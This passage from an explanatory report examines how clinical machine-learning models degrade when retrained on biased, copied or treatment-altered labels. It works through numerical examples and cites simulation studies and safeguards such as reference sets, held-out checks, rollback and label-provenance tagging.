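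According to the formula, having three people label the same case and taking the majority answer is never better than having them label three different cases. At a 15% error rate, 200 readings at three per case would cover 67 cases with 6% of labels wrong, equivalent to 51 correct labels. Using the same readings to label 200 different cases would be equivalent to 98. But Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to a collection of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important than labelling new ones as the error rate rose. The formula is probably too optimistic for neural networks, which can memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

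Results with real annotators' errors also support some relabelling. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), methods that asked for several labels per case tended to beat methods that relied on the single best annotator. A hospital need not relabel every case. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) sent the most suspect chest X-ray labels back first and reached 90% correct labels with a third of the extra readings that random rechecking needed.

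### Requests that nobody answers

If clinicians skipped requests at random, the model would only learn more slowly. Unanswered requests bias the model when how likely clinicians are to answer depends on what the answer would have been.

Suppose the system requests labels for 40 scans with a faint bright line, of which half show blood and half show bone artefacts. Radiologists can dismiss most bone artefacts in seconds, but they have to compare a possible bleed with the patient's earlier scans. In a busy week they answer 16 of the 20 requests that show artefacts and only four of the 20 that show blood. Only 20% of the stored labels therefore record bleeding, although 50% of the scans show it. After retraining, the model gives such scans a probability of about 0.2. If the system requests labels only for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, it no longer requests them for these scans and clears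 them, including the half that show blood.

The hospital could correct this by having a colleague label ten of the 20 unanswered requests, chosen at random. On average, eight would show blood. Each labeled scan represents two unanswered requests, so the estimate is 4 + 16 = 20 bleeds in 40 scans, which is correct. The ten labels would take half an hour at three minutes each.

Night shifts can also skew the labels. Suppose the system sends 300 requests by day, 10% of them for scans with bleeding, and 100 at night, when more trauma patients arrive and 30% of the scans show bleeding. Clinicians answer 90% of the requests by day and 30% at night. Bleeding then appears in 36 of the 300 labeled scans, or 12%, compared with 15% of all 400. Weighting each label by the inverse of its shift's answer rate restores the 15%, provided that the night requests clinicians answered resemble the ones they skipped.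 If night staff skip the hardest scans, the weighting only gives more influence to the easier ones.

*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulations to explore how doctors can mislead themselves in the same way. Researchers learn what a disease looks like from diagnosed patients. If doctors tend to miss one kind of patient, the research will under-represent those patients, and future doctors will miss them too.

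### Labels copied from the model

Suppose the model is wrong on 30 of 100 uncertain scans, and a radiologist who can see its answers accepts half of the wrong ones. Then 15 of the 100 labels are wrong, and by the formula the 100 labels are as useful as 49 correct ones. But on the 30 scans the model got wrong, half the labels confirm its mistake and cancel out the other half. If the radiologist accepted more than half of the wrong answers, extra labels would make the model worse on such scans. The mammogram experiment with made-up suggestions suggests this is a risk even with very experienced readers.

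Heavy workloads could make copying the AI's labels more common. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency for people who checked AI labels to report too few errors, which saved them work.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the effect of label errors over many updates. They used models that predict death and 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a clinician who believes it may choose palliative care, and the patient then dies. The simulation therefore changed the label from "survived" to "died" whenever the clinician trusted a false alarm, and updated the model on the resulting labels.

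Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 die and 900 survive. If the model raises false alarms for 20% of the survivors and clinicians believe all of them, the new data contain 180 false death labels alongside the 100 real ones. If clinicians believe half of the false alarms, the data still contain 90 false death labels.

When clinicians believed every alarm, the false alarm rate kept rising with each update. In a logistic regression model, AUC stayed level because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. A hospital that monitored only AUC would not have noticed the rise in false alarms. Random forest models performed better when updated on clean labels than when never updated, but worse when updated on the contaminated labels. Retraining on only the latest year of data was one of the worst policies, although an earlier study had recommended it for adapting quickly to change.

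The false alarm rate rose more slowly when clinicians believed 50% to 90% of false alarms. Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians whose trust fell as the false alarm rate rose. This slowed the loop for one type of model but not for another, whose false alarm rate on the original training data fell, which kept trust high. Real clinicians would also have to notice the errors for their trust to fall. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn from experience how much to rely on AI. Overreliance can sustain itself when people who rely on the AI check it less, because they then see fewer of its errors.

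A second set of simulations, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes the label. At a 20% false alarm rate, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. Frequent updates did extra harm if the system discarded old cases, but not if it kept all its old data. This is another reason for the rehearsal memory to keep cases labelled before the model came into use.

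They also compared two ways to halve the number of false alarms that became labels. One raised the model's threshold until its false alarm rate was 10%. The other left the rate at 20% and had people correct a randomly chosen half of the false alarms. Correction worked considerably better because it covered confident errors as well as those near the threshold. Even a clinician who catches only half of the model's errors is therefore useful, but a tired clinician may catch mainly the obvious errors.

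Copied errors are hard to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tested three methods for finding mislabelled cases on credit records, and none detected copied errors better than chance.

Copying the model's answers can distort the labels even if the model is usually right. Suppose 60% of scans with a certain appearance show bleeding and the model always answers "bleed". Copying its answers would raise the recorded share to 100%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining was more stable when a model's outputs kept the same mix as the original labels, which here would mean answering "bleed" for a random 60% of these scans. That may be acceptable for generating captions, but hospitals would not want to diagnose patients this way.

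*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested copying without any correction by repeatedly retraining a discharge-summary model on its own output. Physicians could keep less of the text with each generation of the model, and by the last generations they had to rewrite most of it.

### Models that prevent what they predict

A correct prediction can also produce a misleading label if treatment prevents the predicted outcome. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems.

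One simulation divided intensive care records into ten periods, used a model to predict deaths in each period, and retrained it on outcomes changed to reflect how staff acted on its predictions. The threshold was set so that the model always caught 90% of deaths. When treatment saved 5% of the patients the model had correctly flagged, the share of survivors it correctly cleared (its specificity) fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. The simulation also turned 1% of correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score, so averted deaths may not account for the whole fall.

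One model can also spoil the data used to develop another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later developed one to predict death. The new model's specificity was 63% with data unaffected by the first model, 58% when the first model had prevented 5% of the kidney injuries it predicted, and 54% when it had prevented half. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, the retrained model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity and the new one lost 8% to 15%.

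When a model predicts a future event, treatment can change the outcome used as the label. A model that detects blood on head CT doesn't have this problem, because treatment can't change what the scan showed. The problem is also a reason to request labels from clinicians. If a clinician records whether a patient has sepsis now, later treatment can't change that label, but it can change whether the patient deteriorates.

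*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows mathematically that repeated updates can make predictions swing back and forth. For example, suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of deterioration for one kind of patient, so doctors treat them and only 10% deteriorate. The next version, trained on those outcomes, predicts a 10% risk, so doctors stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. Developers already face this risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a Scottish risk score, built while family doctors could see the old version's scores and act on them.

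Never updating a model can also hurt its performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records, and retraining every six months raised average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. But the replay leaves out any effect of the model on care, so this result doesn't conflict with the simulations of feedback.

### Testing the safeguards

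Computer experiments have tested caps on requests per person, but not with tired clinicians. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) assign each case to one labeller, limit how many cases each labeller gets per round, and try to keep the noisiest label as accurate as possible. On standard datasets and car warranty claims, their method had the best or nearly the best accuracy in most settings. But they treat each labeller's accuracy as fixed no matter how many cases they get, so the tests don't show whether a cap prevents errors due to overload. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes fatigue, but assumes it rises by one unit for every 20 labels.

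Clean reference cases have helped in simulations. In 2022, Adam and colleagues tested a method that gives less weight to new cases that would make the model worse on a clean reference set. On the intensive care data, it slowed the decline more than any other remedy except discarding every case the model had flagged, but it also slowed learning when the new labels were sound. Discarding flagged cases also removes most of the real deaths from the training data, because the model flags those too. Vaid and colleagues tried a similar remedy for averted outcomes, removing patients whose predictions clinicians had acted on, but it did not restore the lost specificity.

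Reference labels have to come from people who haven't seen the model's output. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding the output for randomly chosen patients, which could put them at risk once the model is part of standard care. When requesting a label, a hospital can instead hide the output from one reader and still use it in the patient's care. Adam and colleagues propose choosing a random fraction of patients and recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see the prediction, but they did not test this.

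The third safeguard is a check on held-out cases before each update, like the one the Oslo team used for its bleed detector. Contaminated labels can make a better model fail this check. Suppose the held-out set has 100 real bleeds and ten artefacts that the old version flagged and radiologists wrongly confirmed as bleeds. The old version flags all 110 and scores 100%. A new version that finds every real bleed and correctly ignores the artefacts scores 91%, so it fails a rule that allows a fall of at most two percentage points.

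The check should report missed cases and false alarms at the threshold in use, since AUC can hide a rise in false alarms. Even these figures may not be enough to reveal harm from a model that influences treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can remain accurate after deployment and still harm patients. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, the deaths that follow make the predictions look right. A silent trial can't reveal this or any other feedback loop, because clinicians never see the model's output.

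Returning a model to an earlier version is mostly a proposal. The drift controller tested on tissue images could do this, but the published results don't isolate how much the rollbacks helped. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a rollback plan that sets thresholds for suspending the model and allows retraining only after staff have found the cause of the problem.

Restoring the old weights leaves the bad labels in storage, and the model will learn from them again at the next update. The system therefore needs to record where each label came from, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends, and whether the clinician had seen the model's answer. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging data that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when too large a share of the data is tagged. It reports no known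 use in a working system and cautions that clinicians may see the tags as surveillance.

An earlier version of the model may also perform badly on images from a scanner installed after that version was released. The hospital would then have to send those scans back to radiologists, who may already have more requests than they can answer.
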